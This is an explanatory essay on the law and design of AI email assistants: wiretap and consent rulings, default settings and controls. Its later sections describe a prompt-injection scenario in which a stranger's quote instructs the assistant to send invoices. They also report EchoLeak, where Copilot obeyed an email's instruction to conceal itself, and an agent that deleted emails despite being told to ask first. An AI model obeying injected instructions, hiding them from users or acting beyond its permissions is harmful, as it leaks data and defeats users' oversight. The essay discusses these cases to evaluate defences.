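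Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they could amount to a breach of the law. Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2013).

Google first argued that its scanning fell under the Wiretap Act's exception for equipment that a provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Koh read the exception narrowly, as protecting a provider only if the interception helps to transmit the message or is incidental to transmitting it. On the plaintiffs' account, Gmail could have delivered mail without targeting advertisements. Google warned that this reading would rule out basic features like email search and spam control. Koh replied that some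 of these might count as part of providing email, and that a provider could ask for consent to the others.

Google also argued that everyone had consented. Its account holders had accepted terms of service, but Koh found the terms too vague. One clause allowed Google to screen content, but it appeared in a passage about objectionable material such as pornography, so accepting it didn't amount to consenting to scanning for advertising. Another said that advertisements "may be targeted" to stored information, which showed only that Google was able to scan messages, not that it would.

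People without Gmail had accepted no terms. For them, Google relied on implied consent, arguing that everyone who uses email understands that computers process it automatically. Koh found that the cases Google cited showed only that senders accept that the recipient will keep a copy, and that none extended this to another company intercepting the message. She wrote that Google's theory "would eviscerate the rule against interception".

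Koh did dismiss one claim, brought under a separate section of California's law that protects only "confidential" communications. Koh held that the plaintiffs had not shown that email is confidential in this sense, because a recipient can easily forward or print it. On this view, someone who emails a friend takes the risk that the friend will show the email to others, but doesn't agree to let a third party intercept it. The central dispute in the newer cases is whether an AI assistant is more like the friend or the third party.

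### Why the senders couldn't sue together

The plaintiffs wanted to bring a class action on behalf of millions of people. Koh refused to allow this in the same court's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2014). Implied consent depends on what each individual knew, so a jury would have had to decide the question person by person. Some people might have read newspaper articles about Gmail's advertisements, which had appeared since 2004. On a single day, 100,000 people clicked a link beside an advertisement and could read that it was "based on emails from your inbox". Universities that used Gmail also gave their students different explanations. One college told them that a "bot" scanned their emails for keywords, while another only referred them to Google's policies.

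The federal law added to the difficulty because it requires only one party's consent, so a court would have had to ask what each sender's correspondents knew as well as what the sender knew.

Koh did not find that anyone had consented. But few people would pay a lawyer to bring an individual suit over scanned emails, and by July 2014 the plaintiffs had dropped their remaining claims. That year, a Massachusetts court also refused to certify a class over Gmail's scanning, in the *Marquis Class Certification Opinion*.

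Under this reasoning, publicity about scanning makes it harder for senders to sue as a group, even if most of them never saw the news reports, because each report is evidence that some senders knew. The same problem could arise with AI assistants, which have had a great deal of publicity.

### Before or after the inbox

In September 2015 Daniel Matera, a San Francisco resident who had never had a Gmail account, brought a narrower case on behalf of others who had never had one. Koh again refused to dismiss the wiretap claims in *Matera v. Google Inc.* (2016).

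The timing of the scan mattered because wiretap laws protect messages in transit. The plaintiffs in the earlier litigation had pointed out that Google once scanned emails only when the recipient opened them, but began scanning all of them in transit in 2010. Yahoo, facing a similar suit, agreed to analyse emails for content only when they were no longer in transit, according to the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2016).

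Google and Matera's lawyers first proposed much the same arrangement. Google would wait until an email was in the inbox before reading it for advertising, a change that Fortune (2017) described as a technicality. Koh rejected the deal in March 2017, unconvinced that it complied with the law, because Google would still have scanned emails in transit for security and could have used them for advertising later. Koh also objected that the proposed notice didn't make clear to people without Gmail that Google analysed their emails to build profiles of the people they wrote to (Courthouse News, *Judge Finds Gmail Privacy Settlement Inadequate*, 2017).

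In the second settlement, Google agreed to stop scanning email for advertising altogether. Its lawyer acknowledged that Google could have built a system to scan stored mail instead, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Ready to Approve Gmail Data-Mining Deal*. Koh gave final approval on 9 February 2018. The court order, as summarised in MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018), barred Google from processing emails for advertising before delivery. The order was to last only three years because Google said it could not make indefinite commitments while regulation was changing. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Google had broken the law.

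The legal distinction between transit and storage produces odd results for ambient assistants. When Copilot finds the cleaning company's quote three weeks after delivery, it is reading stored mail, and the plaintiffs in *Matera* accepted that wiretap laws don't cover that. Outlook's prioritising feature reads emails as they arrive, so a sender would have a better argument against it. Yet in both cases the same company's software reads the same words, and the sender can't tell which happened.

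### Whose consent the law requires

| Law | Can the recipient consent for the sender? |
|---|---|
| US Wiretap Act | Yes, in most cases |
| California's wiretap law | No |
| EU ePrivacy Directive | Probably not, but the wording leaves room for argument |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No, but a company may not need consent |

Under the Wiretap Act, an interception is lawful if one party has agreed to it beforehand, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Judge Koh held in 2014 that this exception didn't help the Gmail plaintiffs, because Google's purpose was to make money. An office manager who knowingly turns on an assistant therefore gives all the consent federal law requires. The sender's only argument is that the manager never really agreed.

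California requires the consent of everyone involved, as do Florida, Maryland and Pennsylvania. Section 631 of its penal code, which dates from 1967, forbids reading a message, or trying to learn its meaning, while it is in transit. Koh held that this applies to email. The section also mentions messages "being sent from, or received at" a place in California, so a plaintiff could argue that it covers software that reads an email as it arrives. People can claim a fixed sum under the California law without proving a loss.

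Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing messages without the consent of "the users concerned", unless a law authorises it. The sender and the recipient are both users of email, so the natural reading is that both must consent. For years it was doubtful whether the directive covered Gmail. The EU's highest court held in 2019 that Gmail was not an "electronic communications service", and wider EU definitions have clearly covered webmail only since December 2020.

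Matters that the directive doesn't specifically cover fall under the European Union's general data protection law, which since 2018 has been the GDPR. The GDPR requires a company to have a "lawful basis" for using personal data. Consent is one, but it must come from the person whose data it is, so a recipient cannot give it on a sender's behalf. A company can instead rely on "legitimate interests" if it needs the data for a genuine purpose and the person's interests don't outweigh that purpose. A firm could make a fair case for summarising quotes from suppliers, but would find it much harder to justify summarising a patient's letter, because the GDPR requires a further justification for using health information.

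The GDPR also has a household exemption for purely personal activities, including private correspondence. A man who has Gemini summarise his cousin's family news needs no lawful basis. But according to the regulation's preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, which would include Google. The office manager can't use the exemption either, because reading the cleaning company's email is part of the job.

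### Filtering for viruses and reading for other reasons

A law requiring every sender's consent to any automatic reading would also forbid spam filters. In February 2006, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, addressed this problem in an opinion on email screening, *Avis 2/2006*. According to Mondaq's *New EU Guidance on E-Mail Filtering*, the opinion confirmed that virus and spam filtering is generally legal, but imposed burdensome duties to tell people about it. Geist (2006), in *EU Data Protection Working Party on Email Screening*, notes that the authorities also worried about spam filters catching genuine mail and wanted users to control how strict the filters were.

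The authorities treated searches of emails for unlawful or unwanted material differently. They held that such searches aren't necessary for keeping an email service secure, as Crowell & Moring's *European Data Protection Watch Dog Outlaws E-Mail Content Screening* (2006) explains. A provider therefore needs its users' prior consent, or a specific legal basis, even if no human takes part.

The opinion is advisory, and it was written with providers that search for predetermined content in mind, not software that writes summaries. Its reasoning still applies fairly well to such software. A classifier that checks an email for hostile instructions protects the service, much as a virus scanner does. A summary serves no security purpose, so it would need some other justification. If one model did both with the same email, the law would have to treat the two tasks differently. Koh made a similar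 point in 2017, when Google proposed to scan for security first and use the results for advertising afterwards.

### Thele v. Google

In November 2025 two Google users filed a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google*. According to Insurance Journal, they alleged that in October Google had "secretly" turned on Gemini for everyone in Gmail, Chat and Meet, after previously requiring users to opt in. The two sides disagree about what the relevant settings did. The users claimed, among other things, that Google violated California's wiretap law and constitution and the federal Stored Communications Act, which protects messages after delivery (Holland & Knight, 2026).

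In January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs didn't allege that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered any harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*). On 7 July Judge Noel Wise agreed that they had not shown a concrete injury, which anyone suing in a federal court must do. The complaint described what Gemini "could have" learned from people's messages but, according to the ruling, did "not identify what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used" (quoted by Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in class actions).

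Wise allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026). The July ruling was a win for Google, but it doesn't establish that turning on Gemini was lawful or that users had agreed to it. Headlines such as Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) could easily give the impression that it did.

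The ruling also shows how much harder such cases have become to bring. In 2013 Koh held that people could sue over a breach of the wiretap laws without showing any other injury. The US Supreme Court has since tightened the rules on injury, beginning with *Spokeo v. Robins* in 2016. The Gmail complaint also described in some detail a system that scanned all mail, while the *Thele* complaint described a capability.

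Both *Thele* plaintiffs used Google's services themselves. A sender like Matera, who writes to Gmail users from another provider, would in some ways be in a better position. Wise refused to consider an order against future scanning partly because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by "disabling the feature", which such a sender cannot do. But the sender would find it even harder to prove that Gemini had read a particular email, because only the recipient sees the summary and only Google has the records.

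### Otter.ai and the people in the meeting

The lawsuits over AI notetakers are closer to the sender's situation because they involve people who didn't choose the tool. Otter.ai sells software that joins online meetings and transcribes them. According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the host usually turns on this kind of tool, and it starts once people join. Other participants may see a notice, depending on the product and its settings.

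In *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, the plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded people without first getting every participant's consent. The case also concerns the use of customers' conversations to train AI, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Otter argued, as Google had in *Thele*, that the plaintiffs had no concrete injury. *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee was "not persuaded" at a hearing on 3 August 2026.

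Lee's ruling later that month let the main claims go ahead, including those under the federal Wiretap Act, California's wiretap law and an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Lee dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown that they could reasonably expect privacy, as Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports. As in the Gmail case, the ruling means only that the plaintiffs' account, if true, could amount to a breach, and nobody has yet proved what Otter's software did.

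One party's consent normally defeats the federal claim, and a host generally chooses to turn the notetaker on. The claim survived anyway, so the host's choice was evidently not enough to end the case at this stage.

Before the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* said the central question was whether a transcription service is a third-party eavesdropper or a tool of the person who activated it. Federal law generally lets people record their own conversations for their own use, and a tape recorder isn't a third party. California judges have used two tests to decide when a software company is a third party. Under the "extension" test, the company counts as part of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, it is a third party if it could use the conversation that way, even if it never has. In August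 2025, Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

The choice between these tests could matter a great deal for mailbox assistants. A provider that promises not to train its models on customers' mail should do well under the extension test. Under the capability test, the promise would help only if something, such as a contract or the system's design, prevented the provider from using the mail. The capability test suits senders better, because they can seldom find out what a provider did with their words. But it exposes companies to lawsuits over things they have never done, which is in tension with Wise's ruling that a mere capability isn't an injury.

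Other cases may settle the question first. Barnes & Thornburg describe a similar wiretap suit against the notetaker Granola, and suits against another, Fireflies.ai, under the Illinois biometric law. In September 2026 Google was still trying to have a case over its call-centre AI dismissed, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). All of these cases concern companies capturing speech as people talk. A court could rule against every notetaker and still not decide what an assistant may do with an email that has been in a mailbox for a month.

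### The providers' case

Providers can reasonably argue that senders know what to expect. In its motion to dismiss the Gmail case, Google (2013) compared itself to an assistant who opens a business colleague's letters, which would not surprise the sender. The comparison fits AI assistants better than it fitted advertising. An office assistant opens letters to help the person they are addressed to, as Copilot does when it summarises a quote for the manager, whereas Google was reading the mail to sell advertisements.

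It works less well for private mail, since few people expect a relative to employ someone to open letters. Even at work, knowing that a recipient might use a tool is different from knowing that this recipient does. Koh drew that distinction in 2013, though in her 2014 order she accepted that evidence of what a particular sender knew could show consent.

Providers also say that automated processing is not human reading, but this is a fairly weak legal argument. It has some support in the history of the Wiretap Act. A Senate report on the law's 1986 update explained that providers may need to monitor messages to route them, and that this was allowed because it didn't involve people listening in. However, Koh took the passage to be about routing, and California's law expressly mentions "any machine, instrument, or contrivance". The European authorities also objected to content screening whether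 or not a human was involved.

It is stronger as a point about harm. Many people would mind a stranger at Google reading their letter far more than they would mind a program summarising it for the friend they wrote to. But an assistant can also expose the letter to others. If an attacker had exploited the Superhuman flaw, for example, the people who wrote the stolen emails would have lost control over who read them, without having had a chance to refuse the assistant.

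The providers' best argument is that asking every sender for permission would be unworkable, because an email arrives before anyone could ask. It would also be absurd to let a sender forbid software that reads mail aloud to a blind person or translates letters from the town hall for someone who has moved abroad.

In 2017, commenting on a proposed replacement for the ePrivacy Directive, the European authorities recommended an exception for services that a user explicitly requests, such as search, translation and virtual assistants. Only that user would have to consent, and the provider could not use the messages for anything else. The replacement never became law, but the recommended limits seem right. A recipient can fairly accept help with their own mail, but is not entitled to let the provider reuse what other people wrote. An assistant that is on by default would not obviously qualify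 for the exception, because the user may never have explicitly requested it.

### Controls for the other party

Some messaging services let any participant limit what the others can do with a conversation. WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy in April 2025. When someone turns it on for a chat, the participants can't export the conversation, their phones stop saving its photos and videos automatically, and nobody can use its messages with WhatsApp's AI features. One participant can therefore protect messages on everyone else's phones, which no email sender can do.

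The setting controls little beyond WhatsApp's own features. A participant can still screenshot a message, photograph it or copy it by hand, and give it to any assistant. The setting would presumably also not stop an assistant that reads the phone's notifications, as Gemini could on Android.

In May 2025 Signal, another messaging service, began blocking screen capture by default in its Windows 11 application to keep Microsoft's Recall from recording messages. Recall takes frequent screenshots on some Windows computers so that the owner can search past activity, and it could therefore record a private conversation without either person doing anything. Signal used a Windows feature intended for copyrighted films, which makes the protected window appear blank in a screenshot.

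This protects the sender only if the recipient leaves it on, and the recipient may need to switch it off because it can interfere with screen readers and other accessibility software. It does not stop a camera pointed at the screen, or a recipient who pastes the conversation into ChatGPT.

WhatsApp and Signal can offer these controls because each makes the software at both ends of the conversation. An email may travel from a small company's server to Gmail, then on to ChatGPT through a connector, and no one company controls the whole route. The industry could agree on a label that senders use to ask assistants not to read a message, but it would work only if every provider and connected assistant respected it. Phishers would also have reason to use the label, so providers would still have to scan labelled emails for security, and honest senders would have to trust the providers to do nothing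 more.

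## Gmail's default settings and what a user has chosen

Unlike senders, recipients can usually turn an assistant off. Leaving it on counts as a choice only if they know it is running and can turn it off without losing much else. It is not certain that Gmail users meet either condition.

### What Google turned on in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Google began giving two Gemini features to all Workspace users aged 18 and over. One puts a summary at the top of long email threads. The other, "Help me write", drafts an email from a short prompt or reworks one the user has started. Both are on by default, and Google allowed up to 15 days for them to reach everyone. Personal accounts and some Workspace editions already had them, so the November change mainly brought in customers on the remaining editions. In June, eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026)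 had reported that the summaries were spreading to free, paid and Workspace accounts worldwide.

"Help me write" does nothing until the user types a prompt, so anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. The summaries are harder to ignore. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, Ellis (2026) describes planning to ignore Gemini, then realising that it summarised emails whether or not anyone had asked.

Google has introduced other features by invitation. In February, it asked companies to sign up to test AI answers in Gmail search and a version of Help me write that draws on the user's past emails, chats and files (Barnes, 2026, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*). The companies that signed up knew the features were new and had asked for them.

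### Three settings and what each one controls

Google controls Gemini in Gmail through three independent "smart features" settings, none of which is for Gemini alone. The table is based on the lists Google gives administrators.

| Setting | What the user loses by turning it off |
|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs; suggested text and quick replies; cards for travel and parcels |
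| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini's summaries, drafts and answers; flights and other events from Gmail in Calendar; personalised search in Drive |
| Smart features in other Google products | Restaurant reservations in Maps; suggested tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet; use of Gmail by the Gemini app and Google Search |

Thread summaries work only if the first two settings are both on. Google tells people who don't want summaries to turn off smart features, and warns that they will also lose tools such as AI proofreading. It offers no way to keep proofreading but turn off summaries. Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* gives a similar warning to people who want to stop AI answers in search.

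Google doesn't specify which of the two settings to turn off, but Ellis confirms that either is enough. Turning off the first removes the Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, which Gmail had long before Gemini, and puts all mail in a single list. Many people would turn the setting straight back on. Turning off only the second keeps the tabs but removes conveniences that people may miss less, such as flights appearing in Calendar. The second is probably the better one to turn off for most people who just want Gemini out of their inbox, but they would have to compare several help pages to work that out.

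AI Inbox, the briefing page, is a partial exception because it has its own checkbox, labelled "Show AI Inbox". Unticking it hides the briefing but may not stop Gemini from preparing it.

The settings also cover more than they used to. Brinkmann notes that Google added Gemini to smart features only in 2025 (*Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, 2025). Someone who accepted smart features before then, perhaps to track a parcel, agreed to less than the same setting now allows.

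### Europe, the UK, Switzerland and Japan

Gmail's smart features are on by default everywhere except the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Japan, where users have to opt in before Gemini summarises anything. Users elsewhere who don't want the summaries have to find the setting and turn it off. An older Google help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, says that Workspace users in Europe and Japan see a pop-up asking them to choose, unless their administrator has already set a value.

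Google tells users that the default depends on where they live, but tells administrators that it depends on where the organisation's domain is based. It is unclear which rule applies to someone in Paris who works for an American company.

In the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, Google's legal basis for providing the features is the account holder's consent, which leaves open the question of consent from the people who write to them. To improve the features, Google relies on its "legitimate interests". A user can withdraw consent at any time, and Google then stops using their content for the features, but it says the "learnings" it has already developed from that content may persist.

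Brinkmann found Gmail's smart features on in one account, although the regional default was off. This is weak evidence, since the account's owner might have accepted a pop-up and forgotten about it. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* repeated reports that Google was opting users in automatically, and the company later labelled the article a correction. If a security company has trouble establishing what the settings do, ordinary users are unlikely to know what they have agreed to.

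How much a default matters depends on how many people keep it. Valsorda's remark about Gmail's images in 2013, that most users never change the default, probably applies here too. In *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, who runs product development for Gmail, says one type is the everyday user who doesn't want to configure anything complicated. The article doesn't give the size of this group, but whoever sets the default decides for the people in it.

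Google could measure the effect of its default settings better than anyone, by comparing the share of users in the United States and in Europe who have summaries turned on. If most Americans have them on and most Europeans don't, it is unlikely to be because Americans like summaries so much more. Google's help pages don't include these figures.

### What an administrator can decide

Google told administrators in its November announcement that they can disable Gemini features in Gmail. However, it offers a switch for Gemini in individual services only on its Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus editions and some education plans. With that switch, an administrator could turn Gemini off in Gmail for the accounts department and leave it on for sales.

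Google warns that when Gemini is turned off in one application, users can still reach that application's data through Gemini in another. In its example, Gemini is off for Drive, but someone in Gmail can still ask it about a Drive file. Similarly, an employee working in a document could presumably still bring a stranger's email into Gemini's context after the administrator had turned Gemini off in Gmail.

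Administrators on other editions can set a default for smart features, but each user can override it. 9to5Google had earlier reported that administrators were frustrated to find no way to turn Gemini off. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, advises small businesses to decide inbox by inbox, since one that receives bank notices needs more care than one that answers questions about opening hours. Alamo also advises owners to email their staff to explain the decision, because on a cheaper plan that email matters as much as the setting.

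Employees who handle sensitive letters benefit from being able to override the firm's default, because they can turn summaries off in their own accounts even if the firm has turned them on. But a firm that has promised its clients that no AI will read their mail can't keep that promise just by turning summaries off by default, because employees can turn them back on.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

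Microsoft's customers can set a data loss prevention policy that bars Copilot from using emails with a certain sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Microsoft says Copilot doesn't read a labelled item's contents, though the item may still appear among an answer's citations. The policy covers emails sent since the start of 2025 but not calendar invitations.

In January 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising emails despite their confidentiality labels. Customers first noticed this on 21 January, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes a notice in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox was unaffected, but sent replies often include the emails they answer, so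 the model may also have received other people's confidential words. Microsoft began releasing a fix in stages on 10 February. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* warns that confidential emails from before 20 February may have been affected.

According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft called the error a "non-issue". That view has some merit, because Copilot answers with the permissions of the person asking, so the bug would have shown people summaries of emails they had written or could already open. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to "privacy breaches", but that summary is marked as AI-generated, and the published facts don't show that anyone read a colleague's mail.

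Customers complained because, for at least three weeks, Copilot processed emails they had decided should not go through the model at all, perhaps to keep a promise to a client. No attacker was involved, and a user would have noticed only if they happened to recognise something in an answer that the policy should have kept out.

### Choosing when nobody sent the item

Someone who pastes an email into a chatbot has chosen the email, the moment and the purpose, while someone with an ambient assistant may have chosen none of these. Suppose the cleaning company's emailed quote includes an instruction to send the company copies of the firm's recent invoices, and the office manager has never opened the email. It is hard to say that the manager decided to have the assistant read this message, since they don't know it exists.

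Any control the manager has over the email must come from somewhere else, and it could be of different kinds. They may have given permission in advance, or be able to approve what the assistant does, undo it later, or limit whose mail it reads.

### Permission given at setup

On the simplest account, the manager agreed to everything the assistant does by turning it on. They know in general terms what that includes, for example that Gemini will use their "Workspace content and activity", but they can't know what strangers will send. They can stop the assistant at any time by turning the feature off, though they also lose whatever else the setting controls.

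General permission of this kind is legitimate. People agree to many things without foreseeing each instance, and nobody wants to approve every email before a search can find it. This argument works well for the person in Lyon who saw a pop-up and said yes, but badly for the person in Chicago who was never asked. It also gets weaker everywhere as the feature changes, because someone who agreed to parcel tracking hasn't clearly agreed to have a language model read their email.

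Permissions may also give more access than the people who granted them realise. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts worry about how much Copilot can show employees, even when it shows only what they already have permission to open. A company may have left a folder open to all its staff for years without harm because nobody looked in it, but Copilot searches it whenever a question seems related to its contents.

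Permission given at setup does not protect against the hostile instruction in the quote, because the manager allowed the assistant to read incoming mail and that is all the attacker needs it to do. What happens after that depends on the provider's other safeguards.

### Approval of each action

The manager could instead let the assistant read freely but require it to ask before acting. They would then see a request to send several invoices to a company they had never heard of, and would almost certainly refuse. They would learn about the hostile email just before it did any harm.

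Requiring a user's approval for actions can't stop the assistant from reading an email, because it has to read the email before it can propose an action. Approval also doesn't prevent a misleading summary, or a leak through something nobody classed as an action, such as the image that carried data out in EchoLeak.

People also get used to saying yes. An assistant that handles 40 emails a day and asks for approval on a quarter of them would make 10 requests a day, or about 2,500 in a working year of 250 days. If one of those is hostile, it is likely to arrive after the manager has approved hundreds of harmless ones. Even a careful manager may miss it, having learned from experience that reading the requests is a waste of time. This problem, often called approval fatigue, is older than AI. Microsoft's first repair for the worms of 1999 also depended on a prompt, and protected only those who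 answered no. The more recent attack in which SafeBreach opened the windows in a victim's home shows that even an attentive person can approve something without understanding what it will do.

It would help if the assistant asked the manager less often, for example only before it sent something to a new recipient. The manager might then see one request a week and would have a reason to read it, but the assistant would do everything else without asking.

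Software outside the model also has to enforce approval. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software with which people run their own AI agents, reportedly deleted a researcher's emails although the researcher had told it to ask first. This single case doesn't show how often such things happen, but it illustrates the difference between asking for approval and enforcing it. An instruction is only text in the model's context, and the model may fail to follow it. If the surrounding software blocks every deletion until a person clicks a button, the model can't delete mail without approval even when it fails to follow the instruction. A user may find it hard to tell which kind of protection they have, since the assistant asks first in both cases as long as the model follows the instruction.

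### Review and reversal afterwards

A third possibility is to let the assistant act and give the manager a record of what it did, with a way to undo it. This removes most of the interruptions. If the assistant files the quote in the wrong folder or adds an unwanted site visit to the calendar, the manager can fix it in seconds. Even deletion may be reversible if the email goes to the trash first.

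Users can undo changes the assistant makes inside their own accounts, but they can't take back information once it has left. The manager can't recall invoices that the assistant has sent to a stranger. Users also can't undo the assistant's reading of their messages, and according to Google, even turning the feature off may not remove what the company has learned from the content.

Review also depends on an accurate record of what the assistant did. Barnes told Lichtenberg that Gmail's AI answers come with citations so that users can check the original email, which helps when the assistant has simply made a mistake. But the EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied. A record that the model writes about itself is therefore weak protection against an attacker, and the provider's software should keep the record instead. Somebody still has to look at it, and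 a manager who doesn't know about the cleaning company's email has no particular reason to check what the assistant did with it. The manager may learn of the leak only from a complaint.

### Choosing whose mail the assistant reads

The remaining approach is the only one that acts before the assistant reads anything. Microsoft began testing a version of it in the summer of 2026. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), an administrator can now stop Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation. People can still read the email in their inbox, but Copilot can't find, summarise or refer to it. The rule also applies to agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish there.

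The rule checks only the sender's domain, the part after the @ sign, against the organisation's own list. Asböck (2026) notes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that it doesn't inspect the content. An attacker therefore can't get around it by rewording the email. The rule would keep the instruction in the cleaning company's quote from ever reaching the model, and it should also have stopped EchoLeak.

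The office manager would have a rough idea of what Copilot reads, since "Copilot doesn't read outside mail" is easy to remember and Copilot tells users when it has restricted something they asked for. But the rule is off by default, only an administrator, not the office manager, can turn it on, and its general release is not due until January or February 2027.

The rule also makes Copilot less useful. If the manager asked what the firm pays for cleaning, Copilot might still find the contract in the firm's files but would miss every invoice the cleaners had emailed. Because the rule applies to old mail as well as new, people could suddenly get different answers to the same question, as Office 365 for IT Pros points out. A law firm or an estate agency, which works largely from outside correspondence, would lose much of what it bought Copilot for.

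A company could apply the rule only to the people attackers most want to reach, such as executives. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests doing this through administrative units (groupings of accounts). According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot policies don't support these units, but Asböck describes choosing which users a policy covers, so there seems to be another way to limit the rule.

A domain is a rough measure of trust, however. The rule treats a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 set-up as an outsider, even if the two companies have formally linked their systems. It also treats everyone inside the firm as safe. If a colleague forwarded the cleaning company's quote to the manager, the email would come from the firm's own domain, and Copilot could presumably then read the hostile instruction. It could presumably also read instructions sent by an attacker who had taken over an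 employee's account.

A list the manager could edit, which included the current cleaners and left out strangers, would suit more people. Google Calendar's known-senders option works a little like this for invitations. AI Inbox also ignores mail outside the Primary tab, but Gmail decides which emails go in that tab, and a convincing quote from a stranger might well be one of them. Any such list has to deal with the first email from a new client, which is often the one a business most wants to notice. The provenance systems described earlier offer a compromise by allowing the assistant to read a stranger's email without letting it trigger anything important.

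### Secretaries and spam filters

An executive whose secretary opens the post is in much the same position as the office manager. The executive gave permission once, perhaps years ago, doesn't know what has arrived, and sees a letter only after the secretary has read it. Spam filters also read email before the recipient sees it. People don't generally think the executive has lost control of their correspondence.

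A person doesn't have to choose each item for the choice to be theirs. Delegating is itself a way of choosing, and people who receive more mail than they can read have to delegate somehow. A default-on feature also isn't wrong in itself. Few people object to a junk filter they never asked for, because nearly everyone would want one if asked.

The comparison with a spam filter holds only if the assistant just sorts messages. An assistant that can search the mailbox and write to strangers is closer to a secretary.

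The executive chose the secretary, though, and can expect a truthful answer about why a letter went unanswered. A secretary would probably find it odd if an unknown cleaning company wrote to demand copies of recent invoices. Con artists do fool secretaries, sometimes very expensively, so the difference is one of degree. But a trick that works on one secretary may fail on the next, whereas a flaw in Copilot or Gemini can affect many mailboxes on the same day. Secretaries also know who employs them, while a language model can work this out only from the text in its context, including whatever the stranger has written about who is in charge.

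The comparison justifies letting software read messages first, which most people already accept, but it gives much less support to letting the same software act on what it has read.

### Google's case for choice

Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google will always let users choose whether to hand control to an assistant, and that features such as connecting the Gemini app to a person's own data are "totally opt-in". Gemini currently suggests replies, and the user is the "ultimate arbiter" of whether to send them. Google plans for Gemini to propose actions for the user to approve next, and eventually to let users tell it to answer certain kinds of email automatically. Asked about news stories of agents that had deleted whole inboxes, Barnes called them a cautionary tale and said that trust "can be lost very quickly".

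This is a sensible policy for actions because it lets cautious people stay at the first step for as long as they like and gives Google time to find mistakes while a person is still checking. Google also has a strong commercial reason to keep to it, since people who stopped trusting Gmail could switch to another email provider.

The last step will need care because someone who puts "emails like this" on autopilot has approved a category of email, and senders decide what those emails say. A stranger who can guess which kinds of email get an automatic answer can write one that fits. The user would again be relying on permission given at setup, but the assistant would now be able to send mail.

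Google's position is weaker on reading. Outside the regions with different defaults, Gmail summarizes a user's threads without asking, and turning the summaries off also removes other tools that the user may want. A person who has never heard of a setting hasn't chosen it in the usual sense of the word, though Google can fairly say that anyone may change it. Google already had a pop-up that asked users in Europe and Japan, so it could ask everyone else the same way.
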